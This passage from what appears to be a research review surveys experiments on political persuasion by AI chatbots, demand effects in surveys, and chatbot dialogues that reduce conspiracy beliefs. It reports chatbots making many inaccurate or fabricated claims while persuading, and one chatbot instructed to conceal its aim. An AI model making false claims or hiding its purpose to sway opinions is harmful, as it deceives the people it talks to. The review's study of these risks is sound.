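τ (tau) is the SD of the true effects across topics, and σ (sigma) is the SD of people's ratings. The term 4σ²/N is the usual error from sampling people. Each group has N/2 members, so the variance of its average is 2σ²/N, and the variance of the difference between the two averages is twice that. The term τ²/K is the error from sampling topics, which recruiting more people does not reduce. The table shows the standard error in points when τ is 5 and σ is 25.

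| Topics | 3,000 people | 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Spreading the same number of participants across ten topics instead of one cuts the error by almost two-thirds, whereas recruiting ten times as many people for a single topic barely reduces it. A researcher who cares only about the bus-lane rumour can ignore the variation between topics, and the error with 3,000 people is then 0.9 points.

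The formula applies to topics drawn at random, but researchers rarely choose topics that way. Wood and Porter's 52 controversial issues don't represent ordinary politics, but they should have made backfire easier to find. If corrections backfired on one in twelve such issues, the chance of drawing 52 without a backfire would be about 1%. Wood and Porter could still have missed very small backfires.

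### Hundreds of issues and 19 models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the largest study of AI persuasion, covers so many topics that the error from sampling them is very small. Hackenburg and colleagues started with ten policy issues from the polling company YouGov, chosen so that opinion was not already lopsided. For later conversations, they collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove any that were irrelevant, too specific to Britain or about individual people. GPT-4o also wrote 360 policy positions, half liberal and half conservative. A final check by hand left 697 positions. Even if the effect varied between these positions with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would add less than 0.4 points to the standard error of the average.

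That average is still for a particular list of issues, partly written by a language model, from which the researchers had removed questions about named politicians. Their main comparisons are more reliable because they tested all the models, instructions and training methods they compared on a wide range of issues.

The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, two of the most advanced systems of early 2025. On average, persuasion rose by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. Changes developers made afterwards could matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that two versions of GPT-4o were the same size, but the older one moved opinion by 8.6 points and the newer one, which OpenAI had trained further, moved it by 11.8.

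The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In the most successful method, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of models that anyone can download and modify. With this method, a small model that could run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so an actor without access to the largest systems could still build a persuasive one.

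Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple request to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the chatbot to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than the simple request. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The instructions changed other features of the conversation too, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the added persuasion.

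The extra claims were often wrong. The researchers rated 81% of all claims as accurate, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy likewise fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

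False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. David Rand, who worked on the study, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot asked for enough facts will eventually run out of good ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues predicted which conversations would be most persuasive, based on the model, training, instructions and use of personal data. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with an average of 15.2.

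### Two issues, argued from both sides

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models on far fewer topics. Their two experiments covered seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with 19,145 participants. The two issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and whether immigrants without legal status should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They mainly report changes in the share of people on one side of an issue, not points on a 0–100 scale.

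In the first experiment, with 12,988 people, the chatbots argued only for the tuition policy and only against the wage increase. They raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points and opposition to the wage increase by 14, compared with groups that saw nothing political. A campaign video of up to a minute raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 points. A video against the wage increase raised opposition by about 6 points, but that figure came from an earlier study because a technical fault in this experiment had replaced the video with a blank page.

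The second experiment, with 6,157 people, suggests that opinions about tuition are about as easy to change as opinions about the minimum wage, although the earlier results made tuition seem easier. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, whichever side that was. Averaged over both sides, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 19 points on tuition and 17 on the minimum wage.

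The tuition average combines two very different results. Its standard error is 12 points, compared with 1.4 for the minimum wage. For an average of two results, a standard error of this kind is about half the gap between them, so Claude moved opinion by roughly 31 points when it argued for the tuition policy and 7 when it argued against it. The other three models show the same pattern, with smaller gaps. Chen and colleagues point out that the difference could come from the arguments or the people, since only opponents of a policy heard the case for it and only supporters heard the case against it.

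Claude's four results, one for each side of the two issues, imply a spread of about 10 points. With four results, that spread gives a standard error of 10/√4, or 5 points, almost the same as the 5.1 that Chen and colleagues published for Claude's overall effect of 18.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 29 points, which is probably too narrow because it rests on only four results. Chen and colleagues had preregistered a method that ignores differences between topics and would have given a much narrower interval. They switched to one that allows for these differences, and their conclusions held under both methods.

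The ranking of the models is more reliable than the estimate for any one model, because every model in an experiment was tested on the same issues, which cancels out much of the variation between topics. Claude was the most persuasive model on both issues in both experiments. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 16.7 points and Grok 4 by 10.7, a difference too large to be due to chance. The bottom of the ranking is less certain. In the first experiment, Grok 4 was the least persuasive model on the minimum wage when the researchers used the full five-point scale, but GPT-4.1 was the least persuasive when they counted only which side people were on.

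The wording of the minimum wage question can also exaggerate persuasion. A person who had supported $15 and now prefers $12 will disagree with the statement, even though she still wants a large increase. The researchers would count her with people who want no increase. Such cases may not be rare, since Chen and colleagues list offers of compromise among the chatbots' main strategies.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

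Opinions about tuition fees may be easier to change than a choice between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate if their chatbot had supported that candidate rather than the rival. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were free to use facts and evidence.

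| Election | Candidate | Difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These differences combine the effects of two opposing chatbots. Intended votes for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a pro-Harris conversation, and intended votes for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one.

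The American effects are clearly smaller than the Canadian ones, but American voters are not generally harder to persuade. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that support among sceptics rose by almost 15 points on a 0–100 scale when the chatbot argued for the proposal, and that the proposal divided the parties less than the presidential race did.

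Party loyalty is one explanation for the difference. Another is that Americans had already heard almost everything about Trump, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on human campaigns in which voters were easier to persuade about less familiar candidates. The Canadian results partly fit this explanation. Mark Carney had been prime minister for only a few weeks, but Pierre Poilievre had led his party since 2022, and the estimated effect for him was at least as large. The three elections differed in country, candidates and timing, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

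The effect of removing facts also varied by candidate. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. This reduced the rise in intended votes for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but did not significantly change the effect for Carney. An experiment on only one of the two candidates would have been misleading about how much chatbots' persuasiveness depends on facts.

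Small effects can also come from the limits of the scale. More than half of the Americans in the study had already rated their chance of voting at 100%, so no conversation could raise it. Among Harris supporters who started at 100%, the chance of voting was 0.5 points higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after a pro-Trump one. Among those who started lower, the difference was 5.2 points. The small difference in the first group therefore does not necessarily mean that committed voters resist persuasion.

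### Phone calls about public spending

In an experiment published in *PNAS* in 2026, an AI system telephoned people and argued with them. Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. They randomly assigned half to discuss spending on national defence and half to discuss aid to the poor (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*). Before the call, each person answered three questions about each kind of spending, and the researchers combined the answers into a single score.

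Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, describes two- to three-minute calls in which GPT-4o asked people for their opinion and then argued for the opposite one, using one of 14 synthetic voices. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI.

On average, people moved towards the AI's position, more on defence than on aid to the poor. Some of this movement may have been regression to the mean, because the AI always argued against people's first answers. If opinions about defence were less stable, that could explain part of the difference between the topics.

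Busby and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a male voice is more persuasive than a female one, and found no overall difference. The research group's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, emphasises a narrower result, that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. This result has been described as exploratory and in need of further tests.

The study's design makes that result particularly hard to interpret. The researchers chose defence as a stereotypically masculine topic and aid to the poor as a stereotypically feminine one, but the two differ in many other ways, including how much people know about each and which party they associate with it. A study would need to test several topics of each kind to support a general claim about masculine and feminine topics. This is less of a problem for the overall comparison of voices, because people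 heard male and female voices on both topics.

### From unfamiliar policies to firm loyalties

These experiments suggest that the direction of the effect generalises well, but its size does not. People moved towards the position the chatbots argued for on hundreds of British policies, two disputed American ones, public spending, and votes in three countries. But the effect on the American presidential vote was only 2 or 3 points, while sceptics of a little-known ballot measure moved by almost 15. The units differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

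Party loyalty also affects whether people trust the chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with GPT-4.1. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's own party made the correction 28% less effective, so party loyalty weakened the chatbot's influence but did not reverse it. However, this is evidence about a factual belief, not about party loyalty itself.

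None of these studies tests whether a chatbot can change people's religious beliefs or persuade them to leave a political movement. The average effect across hundreds of policies is a reasonable guide to the effect on another policy that people have not thought much about. The American presidential results are a better starting point for commitments that are central to people's lives, though even they may overestimate the effect.

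### From one model to the next

The models tested are also a sample from a population that changes every few months. For Hackenburg and colleagues, the instructions that worked best told chatbots to use information. Chen and colleagues gave their chatbots the same instructions and found no overall benefit. GPT-4o had been among the models that gained most from these instructions, but they reduced the effects of two later OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 (from 17 points to 13) and GPT-5 (from 20 to 11).

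Chen and colleagues also report that the instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but the evidence is weaker. In the first experiment, the gains were less than 1 point for each model, well within the margin of error. In the second, the gains were about 3 points, with large standard errors.

One possible explanation is that GPT-5, without the instructions, often urged people to act, for example by calling their state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of this encouragement. But the change of opinion may have led to the encouragement, since a chatbot might suggest a phone call only once a person seems to agree. The topics could also matter. Chen and colleagues tested two well-known American disputes, on which people may already have heard the main facts, while Hackenburg and colleagues tested hundreds of British issues.

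The 12 results in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis are too few to support the claim in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that most of the variation in results comes from the model, the topic and the format of the messages.

Some findings are more likely to last. Conversations with the leading models have changed opinions in all of these studies, and newer models seem at least as persuasive as older ones. The same research group had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5, but by 2025, all four models in their first experiment outperformed the campaign video on tuition. Claims that a particular technique works, or that one company's models are the most persuasive, need a new test whenever the models change.

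AI research therefore also has the problem of too few topics, although this hardly affects the average that Hackenburg and colleagues report. It can distort estimates of the risk in either direction. Results for unfamiliar policies probably overstate the danger AI poses to an American presidential election, and results from the American presidential race probably understate the danger to a local ballot measure. The choice of models is more likely to make AI look too safe, because the newest model in any of these studies dates from November 2025.

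## Participants who guess what the study wants

People know when they are in a study, and some may report a change of mind they have not had because they think the researchers want one. Testing more topics and newer models would not fix this problem.

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne gave examples of how far people will go to oblige a researcher. Acquaintances who were asked to do five push-ups as a favour asked why, while those who had first agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. Another group was given about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, and told to keep working. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. These trials had only three or four people per group, so they are closer to anecdotes than measurements.

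Orne thought that participants look for clues to a study's hypothesis and try to help confirm it because they want to contribute to science. A resulting change in their answers is called a demand effect.

### From a clue to a changed answer

Suppose a participant rates the bus-lane rumour, reads the ambulance records and then sees the same question again. Like anyone tested twice with something in between, she can tell that the researchers expect a change, and she guesses that they want to show that records correct rumours. The records have lowered her belief only from 70 to 62, but she would like the researchers to succeed, so she answers 55, and the extra 7-point drop is a demand effect.

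The effect disappears if she overlooks the clue, guesses the wrong purpose, doesn't care whether the study succeeds, or can't work out which answer would help. She may also dislike being steered and leave her rating at 70 even if she has changed her mind. Orne believed that people mostly play the helpful participant without noticing it. He also suspected that subtle clues influence people more than obvious ones. Someone who sees exactly what a researcher wants may "lean over backwards to be honest" and err in the opposite direction.

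In a randomised experiment, demand distorts the result only if it differs between the groups:

measured effect = true effect + (demand effect in the treatment group − demand effect in the control group)

A neutral control conversation removes regression to the mean but not demand effects. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for rent control for ten minutes can guess which way the researchers want her opinion to move, whereas a control participant who discussed recycling would not know.

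In backfire research, demand effects should usually favour the correction, because an article that ends with official figures makes it fairly clear which answer is right. They could therefore have made corrections look more effective in the large replications and hidden a small backfire. They could explain Nyhan and Reifler's two backfires only if the conservative students were defying the researchers.

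### Cheering for a party

Partisans may also give false answers to make their own side look good, rather than to please researchers. In this behavior, called expressive responding, people choose the flattering answer whatever they believe. A conservative who reads that President Bush was wrong about Iraqi weapons might defend him by agreeing that the weapons existed.

Answering out of loyalty could produce an apparent backfire. Suppose 40 of 100 conservatives sincerely believe a claim, and a correction persuades 10 of them to drop it. If the correction also annoys 25 of the nonbelievers enough that they say they agree with the claim out of loyalty, agreement rises from 40 to 55 while belief falls to 30. We can't tell from Nyhan and Reifler's data whether something like this happened, because they asked participants only whether they agreed and gave them no reason to answer sincerely.

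A small payment for correct answers gives participants a reason to answer accurately. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) reports that Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that bonuses of roughly 25 cents halved the gap between the parties' answers to factual questions. Nyhan reports a smaller reduction for the best-known disputes. Payment is also a clue that the researchers have a particular answer in mind, and people may give the one they expect to be marked as correct.

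Some partisan answers are sincere. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed Americans small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. People rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when it mentioned the opposing party. Some may have answered to support their own party, but whether a small fall counts as "better" is a matter of judgement, and people may sincerely judge their opponents more strictly.

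A researcher could test whether expressive responding causes backfire by offering a bonus for accuracy to a random half of each group, corrected and uncorrected. If the backfire shrank among people offered the bonus, loyalty would be a likely cause. The same design would be useful for studying AI conversations about candidates and parties, where people have a side to support.

### Giving the purpose away

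If participants want to help the researchers, telling them the hypothesis should make the effect larger. Mummolo and Peterson tested this by repeating five well-known experimental designs in online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some articles emphasised the group's right to free speech. Before the experiment, they told a random share of participants what the researchers expected to find. In some versions, different participants were given opposite predictions.

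Mummolo and Peterson found that knowing the hypothesis did not make the effects larger. They then offered some people 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, it made no detectable difference. Some experienced survey-takers can evidently change their answers to fit a hypothesis, but they seem to do so only when offered a bonus.

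One objection is that the participants may not have noticed the hypothesis. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention (2019)*, a post on a statistics blog, attributes this view to Gaurav Sood. Mummolo and Peterson's checks give it some support. Without being told anything about the hypothesis, 33% of people could pick the right one from a list. On Mechanical Turk, stating the hypothesis raised the share who picked it by only about 10 to 22 points. A participant who has to read and answer a chatbot's messages will be much less likely to miss the study's purpose.

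Mummolo and Peterson also looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. Without any extra information, these people showed an effect 6 points larger in the next experiment, with a standard error of 4. The difference is not significant and, if real, would add only 2 or 3 points to the average effect. But the upper end of the confidence interval is about 14 points, which would add about 5 points to the average, a large share of the effect in an AI experiment that reports a 12-point shift.

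### Pushing answers both ways

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) estimates how much participants' guesses about what a study wants could distort its results. The researchers tell some participants that they expect higher answers than usual and tell others that they expect lower ones. If the ordinary pressure to give the answers researchers want is weaker than these hints, the answer people would give without any pressure lies between the two groups' results.

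Applied to the bus lanes, the method might produce these average ratings:

| Group | Researchers say they expect lower ratings | Researchers say they expect higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 53 | 57 |
| Control | 59 | 61 |

The correction's benefit is at most a fall of 8 points (53 versus 61) and at least a fall of 2 (57 versus 59). Demand could therefore exaggerate the benefit but could not have created it.

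De Quidt and colleagues tested hints about the desired answer on 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, with about 19,000 people. When they merely said that they expected higher or lower answers, the two hints moved answers apart by an average of 0.13 SD. When they said that participants would do them "a favor" by answering higher or lower, the gap grew to 0.6 SD. The method depends on people trying to comply with the hints rather than defy them, which these participants did on average.

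The 12.6-point rise in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study was about half an SD. The gap from the weak hints is about a quarter of that, and the gap from the strong hints is larger than the whole rise. How much of the rise could come from participants doing what they think the study wants therefore depends a good deal on whether they take a chatbot's arguments as a statement of what researchers expect or as a personal request. The tasks were mostly economic games, so the figures may not apply to political opinions, but AI researchers could use the same hints in their own experiments.

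### Asking once, or hiding the purpose

Asking for an opinion both before and after a treatment gives participants an obvious clue about what the study is testing. Researchers can test whether this matters by randomly assigning some people to answer only afterwards. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston did so in 2021 and concluded that researchers should use before-and-after designs whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that this advice rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. Even if the two designs gave identical results, that would show only that the first question adds no demand effects, because the treatment itself could still create them in both.

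Researchers can also hide a study's purpose. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, a field experiment that did not involve AI, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid young Americans to follow particular creators for about five months. They quizzed participants every two weeks, but only about the creators' non-political content. People who followed progressive creators moved to the left by about 0.1 SD compared with people who followed creators who almost never discussed politics, and later directed more donations to liberal causes. They did not become more likely to vote or protest.

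Disguising a study's purpose makes participants less likely to do what they think the researchers want, but they may form some other theory about the study and act on that. Disguise also changes the treatment. In the eight-week experiment, the openly persuasive chat had about ten times the effect of the hidden arguments, but the difference isn't a measure of demand because people also heard the case in a completely different way. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson's review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand. For AI conversations, good design requires more than concealment, because a chatbot can hardly argue for a policy without revealing which side it is on.

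### Real petitions and small sacrifices

People may be less willing to oblige a researcher when doing so inconveniences them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured what people did as well as what they said. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chatbot tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

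Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They could raise further money for it by clicking a button up to 100 times, and the persuasive conversations added 2.3 clicks. The effect on clicks was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

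These results show that AI can influence more than ratings on a scale, but they don't rule out demand effects. The chatbot asked people to sign, and the researchers then asked them in a questionnaire whether they wanted to. Orne's volunteers did hours of pointless arithmetic, so a participant who wants to be helpful might well spend a few minutes filling in a form. A stronger test would offer the petition weeks later, through an organisation with no visible connection to the study.

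Attitude change was a poor predictor of behaviour. The first experiment combined five AI models with three types of conversation. Across the 15 combinations, the increase in support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the increase in signing (r = 0.05). The correlation was also weak in the second experiment, which compared eight persuasive strategies (r = 0.18). Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a chatbot that could combine all the strategies.

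But 15 versions and eight strategies are very small samples for a correlation. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot rather than people, so they don't show that people signed without changing their minds.

In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret this as the difference between persuading opponents and mobilising sympathisers. That seems plausible, though people who already agree with a petition also have the least reason to refuse a researcher's request. If the interpretation is right, studies of attitudes alone will miss an important way AI could affect politics.

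### Against debaters and canvassers

Comparing two persuaders who argue for the same position controls for demand effects better than comparing a persuader with a neutral chat. Participants can tell which way they are expected to move in both conversations, so much of the pressure to comply should cancel out.

Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison in their contests between AI and humans. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The human persuaders in the attitude experiments included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The table shows how far each group moved opinion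 compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

If participants had merely agreed with whatever their partner wanted, all these persuaders should have done about equally well. The online workers' result suggests that such compliance could explain roughly 4.7 of the AI's roughly 13 points at most, assuming that every conversation created the same pressure to agree and that the workers' arguments did not push people in the opposite direction. This limit would be too low if the AI's longer and more confident messages created more pressure than the workers' did.

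The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that the amount of information mattered, although the shorter messages differed in other ways too.

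In a separate experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Because both made the same request, a general wish to please can't easily explain the gap. The stakes were still tiny, and people may give away a bonus they have just received more easily than their own money.

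Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, when 1.9 points of the AI's original 12.9-point effect remained. They argue that people who had only been saying what researchers wanted to hear would not still differ from the control group after so long. This is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points were sincere, because few people would remember which answer had once seemed helpful. It can't show how much of the original effect was sincere, because real persuasion would fade as people forgot the arguments, and a demand effect would also fade once the pressure was gone.

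### When people know the chatbot's aim

If participants simply complied, revealing what a chatbot wants should make them move further towards it. Three studies from 2026 found the opposite.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr divided participants into three groups before they talked to a chatbot. The first group saw no disclosure, the second saw a prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI, and the third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions. People probably learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of each group recognised that they were talking to an AI.

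People who saw the instructions were more likely to say they had looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

A warning can reduce persuasion without revealing the chatbot's position. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% but did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. The chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, so some of the change was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. The warnings may therefore have reduced real persuasion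 by more than 48%.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no significant difference. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so the information could have had a modest effect in either direction.

DiGiuseppe and Robison used partisan distrust instead. Their strongest warning of bias against the participant's party included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. This warning made the chatbot's correction 28% less effective and cut the share of people who completely abandoned their mistaken belief from 34% to 22%. A general message about bias that named no party had significantly less influence.

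In the transcripts of these conversations, people who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. Nyhan and Reifler proposed this kind of counter-arguing as the cause of backfire, but no backfire followed here. Some of the resistance may have been expressive, with partisans refusing to concede a point to a chatbot they associated with the other side. That explanation would suggest a larger effect on strong partisans, but the warning did not work significantly better on them.

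Together, these studies make simple compliance an unlikely explanation for AI persuasion. They don't rule out demand effects, because a chatbot's aim differs from the researchers'. A participant who reads a warning about manipulation and then talks to a persuasive chatbot may conclude that the researchers want her to resist, and do so to please them.

Orne's remark about obvious clues raises the less comfortable possibility that people who saw no disclosure exaggerated their change of mind without noticing, while those who saw the chatbot's instructions took care to answer honestly. The true effect would then be closer to 6.3 points than to 12.6. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked for opinions only straight after the conversation, so their results can't separate this from real resistance to persuasion. Asking again a month later could help. The two groups should then hold similar opinions if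 the disclosure only stopped people from exaggerating, but the group without it should still be further towards the chatbot's side if the disclosure protected people from persuasion.

When researchers compare a persuasive conversation with a neutral one, demand effects probably make AI look somewhat more dangerous than it is. They are much less likely to explain AI's lead over human persuaders. AI could still be more dangerous than attitude studies suggest if it is good at getting people to act on causes they already support.

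## Whether chatbots can correct false beliefs

The worldview theory of backfire predicts that arguing with committed believers will fail or strengthen their beliefs. Conspiracy beliefs should be hard to correct, because many psychologists think people hold them to satisfy a need for certainty, control or uniqueness.

### Arguing with people about their own theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated their statement below 50.

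They then randomly assigned people to one of two conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, each with three rounds of messages. In the treatment group, the chatbot received the person's reasons and rating, and instructions to persuade them the theory was false. In the control group, it discussed a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted about eight minutes.

According to the original article, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of treated participants finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation.

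These figures predate the September 2026 correction, which did not change the overall result. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the article's screening rules did not match those in the published analysis, which made some values hard to reproduce. Costello and colleagues' corrected dataset contains 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second.

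The conversations reduced belief less among people who cared most about their theory, but they did not backfire. In the original analysis, belief among those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview fell by 5.8 points relative to the control group, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Belief also fell by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19, two subjects on which people might be expected to resist correction.

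### Other believers and other messengers

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with a chatbot also weakened unfounded beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the effect, that people defer to a machine they consider neutral. An earlier version of the paper, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, describes a preregistered experiment with 955 people, some of whom held unfounded beliefs that did not involve a conspiracy.

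Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, went further and concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. Their result is also valuable because they work at Dutch and German universities, whereas Costello, Pennycook or Rand took part in almost all the other debunking trials described here.

Beliefs tied to prejudice are a harder test. The Anti-Defamation League's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a preregistered trial with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories. Some discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to debunk it. Others talked to the model about working from home, or only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Belief fell substantially more after the debunking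 conversation than in either comparison group. People who began with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations tailored to a person's information and conversations tailored to their values both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them. The strongest deniers changed most, which the worldview theory would not predict. However, regression to the mean could explain part of this unless the strongest deniers in the control group changed much less.

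A chatbot can draw on decades of evidence against old conspiracy theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots without that advantage. They ran trials within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when little was known about either attack. Belief in the participant's own theory fell by 7.0 points in the first trial and 7.5 in the second, compared with an irrelevant chat. After the attempt on Trump, the chatbot relied less on facts than it had with older theories. It more often urged caution while so much was unknown, or asked people what evidence would change their minds.

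In November 2026 Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the AI Trials Observatory, a review, designed for regular updates, of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites the review's finding that conversations about conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials. That would be 7 to 9 points on the 100-point scale in samples like those above, where the SD is about 15 to 20 points.

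The average is much smaller than the 1.15 and 0.79 SD reported in the 2024 article, whose results made the method famous. It is closer to the 0.38 and 0.37 SD in the trials after the two attacks, but it is still a fairly large fall in belief for a single short conversation.

### What happens when the chatbot lies

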